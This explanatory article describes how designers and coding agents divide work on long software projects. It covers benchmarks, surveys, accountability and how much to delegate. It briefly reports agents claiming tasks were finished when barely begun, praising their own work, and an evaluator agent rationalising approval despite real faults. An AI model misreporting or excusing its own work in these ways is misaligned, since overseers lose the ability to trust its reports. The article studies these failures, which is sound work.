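# Building Long Software Projects with a Language Model: How Designer and Model Divide the Work

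## What a long project with a coding agent involves

A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands by itself. Since 2025, people have used these agents to build and maintain whole programs over weeks or months. The designer is the person who directs the project, whatever their job title. They say what the program should do and judge the result, while the agent writes most of the code.

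A long project with a coding agent can produce a very large amount of code. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a professor of software engineering, worked with agents for twelve weeks on a system that makes course documents accessible to people with disabilities. The project came to 420,000 lines of production code, plus 1.16 million lines of tests, documentation and tooling. He had written about 100,000 lines in his whole career before generative AI.

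### The model and its harness

A language model only produces text. Everything else a coding agent does depends on the harness, the software and rules that give the model its tools and instructions and run it in a loop. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a model plus a harness and names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. According to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, the harness assembles the text that goes to the model, applies the edits, runs the commands, manages permissions and keeps track of the files.

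Each step begins when the model produces a request, such as one to run the project's tests. If its rules allow the command, the harness passes it to the operating system, which runs it. The harness then adds the output ("2 failed, 14 passed") to the text the model receives next. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the designer instead of another request.

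Writers use the word "agent" in different ways. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the programmer Lynch (2026) uses it for the harness alone, and complains that harnesses have lagged behind the models. One harness split a feature of about 1,500 lines into ten subtasks and ran them one after another, although they could have run in parallel.

A better harness can considerably improve a coding agent's performance. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from autumn 2026, reports an experiment in which the software company LangChain changed the harness but not the model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. Under the old harness, the agent had written a solution, re-read its code, and stopped. The largest single gain came from requiring it to run a check before declaring its work done.

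### One cycle of work

In an invented example of this cycle, one person builds a court-booking program for a tennis club over six weeks, with a coding agent writing the code. The program should let members reserve a court online and let the club secretary close courts for a tournament. The club has rules about who may book and how far ahead, some written down and some known only to the secretary.

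The program is stored in a repository, a folder that holds the project's files and the history of their changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, a labelled snapshot the designer can return to if later work goes wrong.

In the second week the designer starts the agent in this folder and states an aim: no member may hold more than two future bookings, a third attempt should produce a polite message, and existing bookings must stay as they are. The agent finds and reads the code that creates bookings, then proposes a plan that lists the files it will change and the tests it will add. Once the designer has approved or altered the plan, the agent edits the code and runs the tests. If any fail, it edits the code again and reruns them. At the end it reports what it changed and what remains uncertain. The designer reads the test output and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed,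 and perhaps tries to book a third court by hand. They then either accept the change and commit it, or say what is wrong and the cycle starts again.

A single request may launch half a dozen programs, though to the designer it looks like one short exchange. In UT Austin's example, the programs are a text search, a few selected tests, a diff, a style checker, a type checker and finally the full set of tests.

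The slides treat approving the plan and approving the result as separate decisions. People may skim a plan because it reads confidently, then accept the result because they liked the plan. The slides recommend that people specify, before the agent edits anything, what evidence will determine whether they accept the result.

That evidence requires a standard to measure the program against. A specification is a written account of what the program must do, precise enough to check the code against. An acceptance criterion is one checkable condition that a piece of work must meet to count as done, such as "a member with two future bookings cannot make a third." A test suite is a collection of automated checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do.

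An *oracle* is anything used to tell a right result from a wrong one, such as a test, an older version of the program, a published standard or a person. A test is enough for the two-booking limit. But only the secretary can say whether a junior member's bookings count towards a parent's limit, and no test helps until then.

A regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. Suppose the program records a closed court as a booking in the secretary's name. The new limit then stops the secretary from closing more than two courts for the tournament. The agent has done what the designer asked, and every test of the limit passes. Only a test of court closures or a complaint from the secretary would reveal the regression.

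### From completing lines to working unattended

The first widely used tools completed the line that a programmer was typing. GitHub Copilot, announced on 29 June 2021, could also generate an entire function from a comment in plain English, as Monperrus recounts in *from fse 2009 paper to copilot and beyond*. In 2023 and 2024, programmers began describing problems in a chat window and pasting the answers into their files. Lynch worked this way until trying an agent in February 2025. That agent edited files directly and fixed its own errors, but it often reported tasks as finished when the work had barely begun. Anthropic introduced Claude Code the same month, and Ververs and colleagues date the mainstream use of agents from its release.

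Many programmers date the next change to the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, described the step between models as small but said it opened up "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems". *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand around that time, after almost four decades of programming, and now directs agents. These programmers are enthusiasts, but measurements also support their impressions.

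The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. These hours measure the task's difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than the person. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The second estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had too few long tasks. METR has since added longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 the latest models could finish tasks that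 take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week of these tasks amounts to less than a sixth of the booking program, because the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the people it measures models against to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and warns that agents do worse on messier work. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

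Figures from daily work are lower than the benchmark suggests, though they too are rising fast. OpenAI, which sells coding agents, estimated how often they finished its own researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
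| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching a model's training for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

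*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the gap as its main argument against forecasts built on benchmarks. It reports that, at 80% reliability, the horizon projected from benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI sees in-house. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the benchmark figure is estimated from a general index of model capability, but it seems hard to deny that the gap is large. Organisations also vary in how well they use the tools. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 McKinsey study in which 25% of organisations reported at least a twofold improvement in productivity and 30% reported a decline.

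### Why weeks of work differ from one task

A benchmark task starts from a fixed state and ends when the checks pass. The booking program, by contrast, has to change every few days for six weeks to meet new requests, and each change builds on the previous ones.

A session is one continuous run of work with the agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only what someone wrote down. A new session starts from the instruction file, a page of standing notes in the repository, and from whatever else the agent opens. Within a session, the agent can work from only a limited amount of text, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), written when Opus 4.5 was released, gives its context window as 200,000 tokens.

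The UT Austin slides describe how an agent, which doesn't remember earlier sessions, may call the existing code a mess and offer to clean it up, even though the same agent wrote it the day before. Some designers make use of this forgetting. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a script that starts a fresh agent for each item on a task list and gives it the context it needs, so that no outdated context carries over.

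The code that each change must fit also keeps growing. The case that Davis and colleagues studied had 420,000 lines, which at roughly ten tokens a line would fill a 200,000-token context window about twenty times over. An agent on a project of that size works from a selection of files. If it misses the file that already calculates court fees, it may write a second calculation, and the two can give different results.

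New requirements emerge during the project. The accessibility system began as a few trial questions to ChatGPT and became a command-line tool for PowerPoint files. Colleagues who saw it asked for PDF support, and Word and Excel came later, so nobody could have written the full specification in the first week. The tennis club will discover in week three that it has never decided what happens to a booking when it rains. An agent may not ask about such a gap. Davis and colleagues point out that when a constraint is missing or ambiguous, the agent may infer a requirement that no one intended.

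*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that tests this situation directly with 101 assignments in a simulated software company. The requirements for each assignment are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of the gap arises because an assignment with many conditions fails if any one of them is not met, but the lower figure matters more to a designer who needs the whole assignment done.

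Early mistakes also become harder to fix as later work builds on them. Suppose that in week one the agent stores only the start time of each booking, because every booking lasts an hour. In week four the club's coach asks for ninety-minute lessons. Correcting the mistake in week one would have taken a few minutes, but now the calendar, the reminder emails and the fees all depend on bookings lasting an hour. The agent can patch each place separately, which is quick but leaves the assumption in the code to cause problems with the next request. Or it can rebuild the way the program stores bookings, which could break working features.

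The designer's own understanding of the program can fall behind as well. The professor's repository recorded 18,662 commits in twelve weeks, about 220 a day, which is more than anyone can read carefully. Davis and colleagues argue that if the designer insists on inspecting everything, human attention becomes the bottleneck and most of the speed is lost. Inspecting less means that the designer has never seen a growing share of the program, and by week six they may have to approve a plan that involves files they have never opened.

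## Who decides, who executes and who answers for the result

A designer who approves a plan for files they have never opened has taken part in the work, but it is hard to say how. "Division of labour" is too broad to describe their part, because it covers four things: deciding what is wanted, deciding how to build it, doing the work, and answering for the outcome.

The coach's request for ninety-minute lessons involves all four. Someone has to decide whether a lesson counts as one booking towards a member's limit of two. Someone has to choose how the program will store a lesson, perhaps by adding an end time to every booking or reserving two one-hour slots in a row. Someone has to edit the code and run the tests. If the new version loses bookings, someone has to explain this to the club and repair the damage.

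Deciding what to build and deciding how to build it are harder to separate than they look, because a technical choice can also settle what the program does. Anthropic's study of coding sessions draws a similar line between planning and execution decisions. For example, if a club's booking program stores a lesson as two one-hour bookings, a member who books one lesson has reached the limit and can't reserve a court for an ordinary game, even though nobody at the club chose that rule.

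Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, attribute the usual definition of accountability in governance research to Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, a person who answers for an outcome has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences. For the designer of the booking program, the forum is the tennis club.

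### The RACI scheme

Project managers often record who does what in a table called a RACI matrix. For each task, it lists who is *responsible* (does the work), who is *accountable* (answers for the result), who is *consulted* (gives advice beforehand) and who is *informed* (needs to know). Several people may share the work, but by convention only one is accountable. The terms can be confusing, because people who call a designer "responsible for" an agent's code usually mean that the designer is accountable for it.

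For the ninety-minute lessons, a sensible matrix might look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how a lesson counts towards the limit | Secretary | Secretary | Coach, designer | Agent |
| Choose how to store a lesson | Designer | Designer | Agent | Secretary, if the choice affects a club rule |
| Edit the code and run the tests | Agent | Designer | Secretary, if a rule is unclear | Coach |
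| Release the new version | Designer | Designer | Secretary, who tries it first | Members |

Ververs and colleagues use the same scheme to summarize how four early adopters worked with agents in 2025. The human was responsible for nearly all tasks, especially those that laid the foundations for later work. The agent was responsible for a few, and they shared others, such as research and understanding existing code. The human could consult the agent, for example about an unfamiliar program, but the agent was never accountable.

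"Informed" matters more with an agent than with a human colleague. A colleague who misses an announcement may hear about it at lunch, but an agent has no such informal way to find out. If nobody records the secretary's ruling on lessons, a later session may produce code that breaks it.

### What programmers keep and what they hand over

The four early adopters were Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. All were established programmers before coding agents existed, and all had published detailed accounts of working with these agents. Ververs and colleagues chose them because readers could often inspect the resulting software, and because the four programmers reported failures and declared no ties to the companies that sell the tools. The researchers labelled each paragraph of these accounts by its main action or responsibility, then grouped the labels into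 nine categories.

All four programmers themselves decided what the software was for, how to structure it, what information to give the agent, how to divide the work and whether the result was good enough. The agents had no authority to decide, though they may have done most of the work by volume. They drafted specifications, suggested alternatives, wrote and tested code, and did mechanical clean-up.

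The four also agreed that they were accountable for the code, whoever wrote it, but in practice this meant different things to each. Ronacher reviewed every line. Willison held that programmers must deliver code together with proof that it works. Hashimoto refused to ship code he didn't understand and insisted on a final review by hand. Steinberger admitted to reading little of the code, but kept track of its components and how they fitted together.

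The researchers ran a survey from 4 August to 15 September 2026 to see whether this division of roles held more widely, and collected 413 records. They removed 132 people who had answered too few of the central questions, 33 who had given the same answer throughout and 6 who had failed an attention check. Of the remaining 242 respondents, 171 used coding agents at least monthly, 69 did not, and 2 had left out answers needed to classify them.

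Respondents rated who should do each of 19 tasks on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table shows agent users' answers for eight of the tasks, with the two points at each end of the scale combined.

| Task | Human alone or mainly | Both about equally | Agent alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
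| Decide what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judge which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Review a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Split work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implement a change and check it with tests and similar tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |
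| Carry out mechanical clean-up and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |

Most users want to set the standard and make the final judgment themselves, and most want the agent to write the code. They disagree about the tasks in between, such as review, where as many would rely mainly on the agent as on the human. Non-users would delegate much less, and 59% of them want the human to do most or all of the implementation. Almost all non-users (96%) would also keep the final judgment.

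The researchers used the 2025 writings to predict the survey answers for 15 of the 19 tasks. Eleven predictions held for agent users, two were inconclusive and two failed. Those last two concerned judging which information matters and splitting work into reviewable pieces. The early adopters had treated both as human tasks, but the survey average fell in the middle of the scale, which the researchers classify as shared. They attribute the change to agents that are better at planning and managing their own context.

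That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey compares four writers, whose preferences the researchers inferred from blog posts, with a different and much larger group, so it does not show that anyone changed their habits. The average answer was "shared", but only 30% of respondents thought human and agent should split the work about equally, and the rest leaned one way or the other.

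The sample has other limits. Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups, so the respondents do not represent any definite population. Of those who named a country, 63% worked in Germany, and 87% of those who gave a gender were men. German respondents' average answers differed from everyone else's by no more than about a third of a point, so nationality probably matters little, but people who answer a survey about AI on LinkedIn may be unusual in other ways. The questions also asked who *should* do each task, so the answers show what people want, which may differ from what they do.

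A study at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, found a similar preference for human control. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 of the company's developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. They then placed 1,535 answers on a scale of five levels:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only once the developer has signed off.
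4. AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

In 74% of the answers, developers would go no further than level 3. For design and planning, the typical limit was level 2.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI go beyond suggestions. The odds that they would let it do so fell by about 18% for each standard deviation increase in felt accountability. The study measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that accountability caused the reluctance.

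### Clean hand-offs and continuous joint work

Two people can divide tasks with an agent in the same way and still work with it very differently. Ververs and colleagues described two styles to their respondents. In the first, the human and agent split the work cleanly, with hand-offs that the human can inspect. The human is free while the agent works, but must then judge the result. In the second, the human and agent solve the task together throughout. This takes continuous attention, but leads to few misunderstandings and gives the human a good grasp of the result.

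Agent users' preference for joint work depended heavily on the task. For a familiar kind of change in code they knew well, where they could easily check the result, 34% leaned towards joint work. The share was 78% when the task involved an unfamiliar part of the system or subtle requirements, mistakes would not be obvious, and they would have to maintain the result.

In 154 written answers, respondents explained what they wanted and why. Prechelt, one of the researchers, analysed the answers with Claude Opus 5, which applied most of the labels. The team considers the labels too imprecise for counting, but good enough to identify the kinds of reason people gave. Respondents favoured a clean split when the goal was clear and they could check the result easily. The split let them work faster or do something else in the meantime. They favoured joint work when they did not know the code or expected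 the agent to be unreliable. In those cases they wanted to understand the result, learn something or keep the work on course. When working jointly, they often questioned the agent about its code until they understood it.

Many respondents combined the two styles. They agreed with the agent on the problem and the solution, let it build the solution alone, and then reviewed the outcome. Some called this whole process "collaboration", including the parts they delegated. Ververs and colleagues expect such differences to cause friction in teams, since members may use the same word for different ways of working.

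A few answers were about personal taste. One respondent, after almost 30 years of coding, never wanted to write another line. Another enjoyed programming as a craft and found reviewing an agent's work boring. This person wrote that boredom can turn approval into a formality: "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

In the booking program, the limit of two future bookings suits a clean split because a few tests can show whether it works. Adding an end time to every booking is better done jointly, because it affects so much of the program and a mistake may not show up until the treasurer adds up the month's income. Splitting this work cleanly would take less of the designer's attention that week, but would leave them less able to explain what went wrong when the treasurer asked.

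### The agent drafts the plan and the designer glances at it

Suppose the agent proposes to store each ninety-minute lesson as two one-hour bookings. In a two-page plan, it notes that all existing tests will still pass. The designer reads only the first paragraph and approves the plan after ten seconds. Two weeks later, members complain that one lesson uses up their whole booking limit. Who decided that a single lesson should use up the limit?

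According to the project's records, the designer made the decisions. The designer also counts as the decision-maker on the five-level scale, because nothing could happen until the designer had signed off. But the records prove little. Farrag and Saber read the documentation of four coding agents and the legal terms of seven providers. Two of the four agents can require approval of a plan before they edit anything, and only in a mode that the user has to switch on. People can approve a change without reading it, and the record shows only that someone with the authority to approve it did so, not what they understood.

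*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will often approve it. Conditions such as overload and urgency can give subordinates more real authority. The theory concerns people with their own interests, which a coding agent need not have. But the point about information applies here, because the agent had processed the code that stores bookings and the designer had not looked at it.

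The Microsoft survey fits this account. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were more willing to give up required sign-off on more demanding tasks, with the odds of doing so rising by about 20% for each standard deviation of demand. So people may be most willing to give up a decision when they have the least time to think about it.

Frequent requests for approval can make the problem worse. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) led a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a software-design conference in July 2026. Their paper, *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, uses the term "fly-by approval" for consent that has become routine, like dismissing a website's cookie banner. One participant worried that an architect who accepts a working solution from an AI may never learn what the other solutions were. In the booking example, the plan did not mention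 the option of storing an end time, so the designer could accept or reject the plan but never compared two ways of storing a lesson.

Arguably, the designer decided to go ahead, while the agent's plan determined how the program stores lessons. That choice also set a club rule that the secretary should have decided. The designer still has to answer for approving the plan.

A quick approval can still be a considered one. Suppose the designer had already asked the secretary, written down that a lesson counts as one booking and added a test for it. Ten seconds might then be enough to approve a plan that respects the rule, because they had already made the important decision. Reading time is a weaker test of an approval than whether the designer knew of an alternative and could say why they preferred this option. A plan can make that easier by listing the choices it contains and what each would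 mean for users. One respondent to the Berlin survey wanted the agent to present "a small number of material decisions at checkpoints" and otherwise to work alone.

### Why a person has to answer for the code

Among programmers, the view that accountability must stay with a person is close to unanimous. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 90% of agent users and 94% of non-users agreed that developers should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as for their own. Participants in the conference discussion took the same view, and one of them insisted: "It should never be 'the AI did it'." This shows that the norm is strong, but not that it is justified. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

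1. When a program does harm, someone has to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences.
2. A coding agent can't do this. It can produce an explanation, but it has no money, job or reputation to lose, and no memory of the work unless someone kept a record.
3. The company that sells the agent has not agreed to do it.
4. The designer chose to use the agent and could have held back the result.
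5. So the designer has to answer for it.

The third premise describes current contracts, which could change. Farrag and Saber quote the terms of Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Those terms make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for "bearing all risks" of using them. Cursor also offers a product that can approve low-risk changes itself, but the user still answers for the code. GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate the output before using it. Some participants in the conference discussion could imagine the maker of the AI paying for the damage instead, as the maker of a self-driving car might.

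The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. A designer who has not read the code, and could not have read it in the time available, had no real opportunity to hold it back, so their accountability is only nominal. Farrag and Saber cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

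Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) state the objection more precisely in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They distinguish the authority to approve a decision from the capacity to understand it, which means having enough time and skill to work out what a change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum occurs when someone approves a change but nobody has both authority and capacity. This becomes unavoidable when agents produce changes much faster than people can understand them and each change still needs an individual's approval. Adding automatic checks may not help, because busy reviewers tend to look at the green tick instead of the code.

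The argument is conceptual and without data, but figures from real projects give it some support. The accessibility project made about 220 commits a day, so one person approving every commit in a ten-hour working day would have less than three minutes for each.

The usual reply is that people can answer for something without knowing every detail of it, provided they control the right things. One participant in the discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues thought people could still be responsible for a component without knowing its internals, as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside. Choudhuri and colleagues propose that developers should answer for how they reviewed the work as well as for the finished product. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves suggest something similar, making someone accountable for a batch of changes or a whole system. Their other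 options are to slow the agents down, or to let the system act on its own and hold the organisation liable.

This reply works quite well for a designer working alone, who already answers for the whole program. They don't need to read the calendar code if they can check that the calendar shows every booking at the right time. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Many changes to the booking program are neither, because the designer can return to an earlier commit. But a wrong email to 300 members can't be recalled, so the designer should check any change that sends one much more carefully.

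But the reply depends on the designer knowing what to check. Every test of the two-booking limit passed, yet the program stopped the secretary from closing courts for the tournament. Somebody had to realise that closures mattered before anyone could check them from outside. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the job title but can no longer follow what they approve. Such a person can't choose sensible checks either.

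Designers must also be free to slow down or refuse. Some participants in the conference discussion doubted that society would accept one person answering for a huge system, and thought an organisation would need enough staff to oversee it properly. If an employer allows only three minutes for each change and forbids delay, the designer has little power to hold back a change, so it makes more sense to hold the employer accountable for the result.

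## How large a step to hand over

The *unit of delegation* is the amount of work an agent does between two human judgments. A judgment here means that a person looks at the work, or at a plan for it, and can change what happens next. Approving an agent's command without reading it does not end a unit, and neither does an automatic test, because no person has judged the work. A unit may be a two-line fix or a whole application that takes an agent six hours.

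The right step size depends on how easily the designer can check the result, how far an error spreads, how reliable the model is, and how well the designer knows what they want. A small calculation shows how the first three interact.

### Checking ten steps one by one or all at once

Suppose the agent needs ten steps to add support for the coach's ninety-minute lessons. It has to add an end time to bookings, convert the old bookings and detect overlaps, then update the calendar, the booking form, the two-booking limit, the reminder emails, the court closures, the fees and the treasurer's monthly report. Each step builds on the ones before, so an error spoils every later step. For illustration, assume that the agent gets any step wrong with probability *p* = 0.1, including a step it is redoing, and that the designer's check always finds the earliest error.

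If the designer checks after every step, the agent redoes only a faulty step. When each attempt fails with probability *p*, a step takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, so the expected rework for *n* steps is *np*/(1 − *p*), or 1.1 steps.

If the designer checks only at the end, the chance that all ten steps are right is 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). If any step is wrong, the agent redoes the earliest wrong step and all later ones, and the designer checks again. The expected rework is now *n*(*n* + 1)*p*/[2(1 − *p*)], or 6.1 steps.

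| When the designer checks | Rework, 10% error rate | Checks, 10% error rate | Rework, 1% error rate | Checks, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1.1 steps | 11.1 | 0.1 steps | 10.1 |
| After every five steps | 3.3 steps | 3.1 | 0.3 steps | 2.1 |
| Only at the end | 6.1 steps | 2.1 | 0.6 steps | 1.1 |

At a 10% error rate, checking every step saves five steps of rework and requires nine extra checks. If a step takes the agent half an hour, and an hour of the agent's time counts the same as an hour of the designer's, checking every step is worthwhile if each check takes less than about 17 minutes. At a 1% error rate, each check would have to take less than a minute and a half. A single extra check halfway is often the best choice, since it removes almost half the rework.

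The calculation leaves out several factors. Real checks miss errors, and an error is harder to trace in ten steps' worth of code than in one, which favours short steps. But half an hour of an agent's time usually costs less than half an hour of a person's, which favours longer steps. And if the ten steps were independent, the agent would redo only the faulty ones no matter when the designer checked, so a late check would cause no extra rework.

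The calculation also assumes that everyone knows in advance what counts as an error. The coach might see the finished calendar and only then realise that lessons need a ten-minute gap between them. The agent has made no mistake, but it still has to redo the work.

### What happens when requests come in stages

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared large and small hand-overs directly in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. They gave 12 models 61 tasks, each extending an existing program. The final requirements and checks were the same in every arrangement.

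| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with failures reported along the way | 64.1% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, also improved, from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%. How much of this gain comes from the smaller steps is unclear, because the staged runs also gave the agent more turns to work in. Reporting failures increased token use by 47%. A program wrote these reports from the check results, and a human designer would overlook some of the failures.

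A designer often can't ask for everything at once. In these tasks, 85 of the 147 groups of requirements that arrived after the first request depended on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier.

An older study, *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It followed 19 Microsoft developers as they used an agent on 33 open issues in programs they already knew. Some pasted in the whole issue and asked for a solution, while others split it into sub-tasks. Those who split the work succeeded more often, but wrote an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for those who didn't. The sample was small, the developers chose their own approach, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now very old, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

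### Common ways to cut up the work

Approving a plan before the agent edits anything splits the work into two units, the plan and the build. A wrong plan wastes a few minutes, while a wrong build may waste hours. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, reports that all four of the model providers' agents it examined now have a mode for approving a plan first.

*Agentic Engineering*, a programmer's account from March 2026, describes a project run this way, in which agents wrote all the code. The programmer picked each feature from a list, planned the approach with Claude before it wrote any code, then tried the result and passed on criticism from a second agent. A series of short sessions produced about 35 features, with 7,300 lines of code and 6,600 lines of tests. Planning took much of the time, perhaps most of it.

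A **thin slice** is a small piece of the program that works from end to end. For the lessons, the first slice might let one member book one ninety-minute lesson and see it in the calendar. If the agent instead finishes all the storage code, then all the screens, then all the emails, nobody can try anything until late. Slices matter more with agents because agents often check the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had either skipped a check of what the user would do or tested a stand-in, such as an internal function. A designer who can book a lesson in the browser can check the program without relying on the agent's choice of test.

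Akita's *From Zero to Post-Production in 1 Week* describes 274 small commits made over eight days in February 2026, each of which had to pass automatic checks that took about 22 seconds. Two weeks earlier, on another project with the same agent, Akita had concentrated on features and put off tests. That project produced 212 commits in 19 days. Its main file grew from 506 lines to 4,990, and Akita stopped six times for a large reorganisation. Akita attributes the difference to discipline. That may well be right, but the projects were of different kinds, and counting commits favours the project with smaller ones.

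**Throwaway prototypes.** When the designer doesn't know what they want, the agent can quickly build prototypes for people to react to. The tennis secretary may be unable to describe a good screen for closing courts but can easily choose between two that work. The designer then writes down which one the secretary preferred and why, deletes both, and asks the agent for the real version. Deleting them is hard because they seem to work, but keeping one would also keep every shortcut the agent took.

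A trial on a few files suits a repetitive change, such as converting 60 email templates to a new format. The designer picks three templates that differ as much as possible, lets the agent convert them and reads the results closely. The designer then adds any corrections to the instructions before the agent converts the other 57, so that a mistake in the instructions isn't repeated in every template.

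When an attempt goes wrong, the designer can restart instead of patching it: return to the last good commit, add what they have learned to the request, and begin a new session. Developers seldom do this. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, participants went back to an earlier point on only 15% of issues, and a few said afterwards that repeated correction could lead further down a wrong path.

Feng and colleagues found that when a stage failed its checks, the agent fixed everything within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. It often repaired the reported fault but left another requirement unmet. This is a good reason not to count on a third or fourth correction. However, Feng and colleagues didn't test whether restarting works better, and a restart also throws away the parts that worked.

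### Three projects and their step sizes

Three programmers who directed agents on their own projects have described how much they handed over at a time.

The programmer behind watgo, a set of WebAssembly tools written from scratch in Go, first worked out the design with an agent and stored it in the repository. The programmer then asked the agent for small changes, choosing their order, and fully reviewed almost all the code before it went in. Occasionally one change contained several days' worth of work, and the programmer spent hours telling the agent how to clean it up. This still saved time overall, though less than enthusiasts promise.

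*Updating a side project with AI in 275 commits* (Hoyt, 2026) describes turning a wedding gift registry into a builder of wedding websites. The work took about ten full days in mid-2026, mostly with Claude Opus 5. Hoyt wrote the first packages by hand to show the agent what kind of code to write, then asked for one feature at a time, reviewed the code and tried it in a browser. A small feature took 10 to 15 minutes and a large one an hour or two. By the end, Hoyt was only skimming the tests. Hoyt guesses that the work would have taken three times as long without AI.

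In *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project*, Blake (2026) describes rebuilding a program from scratch after being unhappy with an earlier, largely AI-built version. For larger features, Blake prepared a written specification before any code. The agents put each change on a separate branch, Claude and Codex reviewed each other's work, and Blake read every change before it reached the main version. By early December, after just over a month, the new version had all but one of the old version's real features, plus many new ones. Blake measured nothing but had a "gut" feeling that this was a vast improvement.

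The agents' code usually worked in ordinary use but mishandled time zones, empty screens and dropped connections. The agents also kept adding helpers and options. Each addition looked reasonable, but together they bloated the program. This is an early form of the structural erosion that later changes can make worse. Blake ended up writing "keep this as small as possible" into nearly every task.

All three know how to program, and none had a comparison project without agents, so their reports are weak evidence of how much time a beginner would save. They are more useful for judging step size. Hoyt's steps were mostly small, but two large ones succeeded almost at the first attempt: moving the old gift registry into the new site, and writing a tool to transfer the old database. In both cases an earlier system defined most of what the result should do, and Hoyt could compare the result with it.

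### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an account of how far a single hand-over could go. Its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran typed one sentence and judged the finished application hours later. Between those two points, three agents with separate roles did the work:

1. The *planner* expanded the sentence into a full product specification. It left out technical detail, because an early technical mistake would have spread into everything built afterwards.
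2. The *generator* built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
3. The *evaluator* clicked through the running program as a user would, graded it, and sent it back if any grade fell below a fixed threshold.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract", a list of what the sprint would deliver and how to test it. One sprint had 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone. The harness needed a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. At first, even the separate evaluator was poor, because it found real faults and then produced reasons to approve the program anyway. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions until its grades seemed reasonable.

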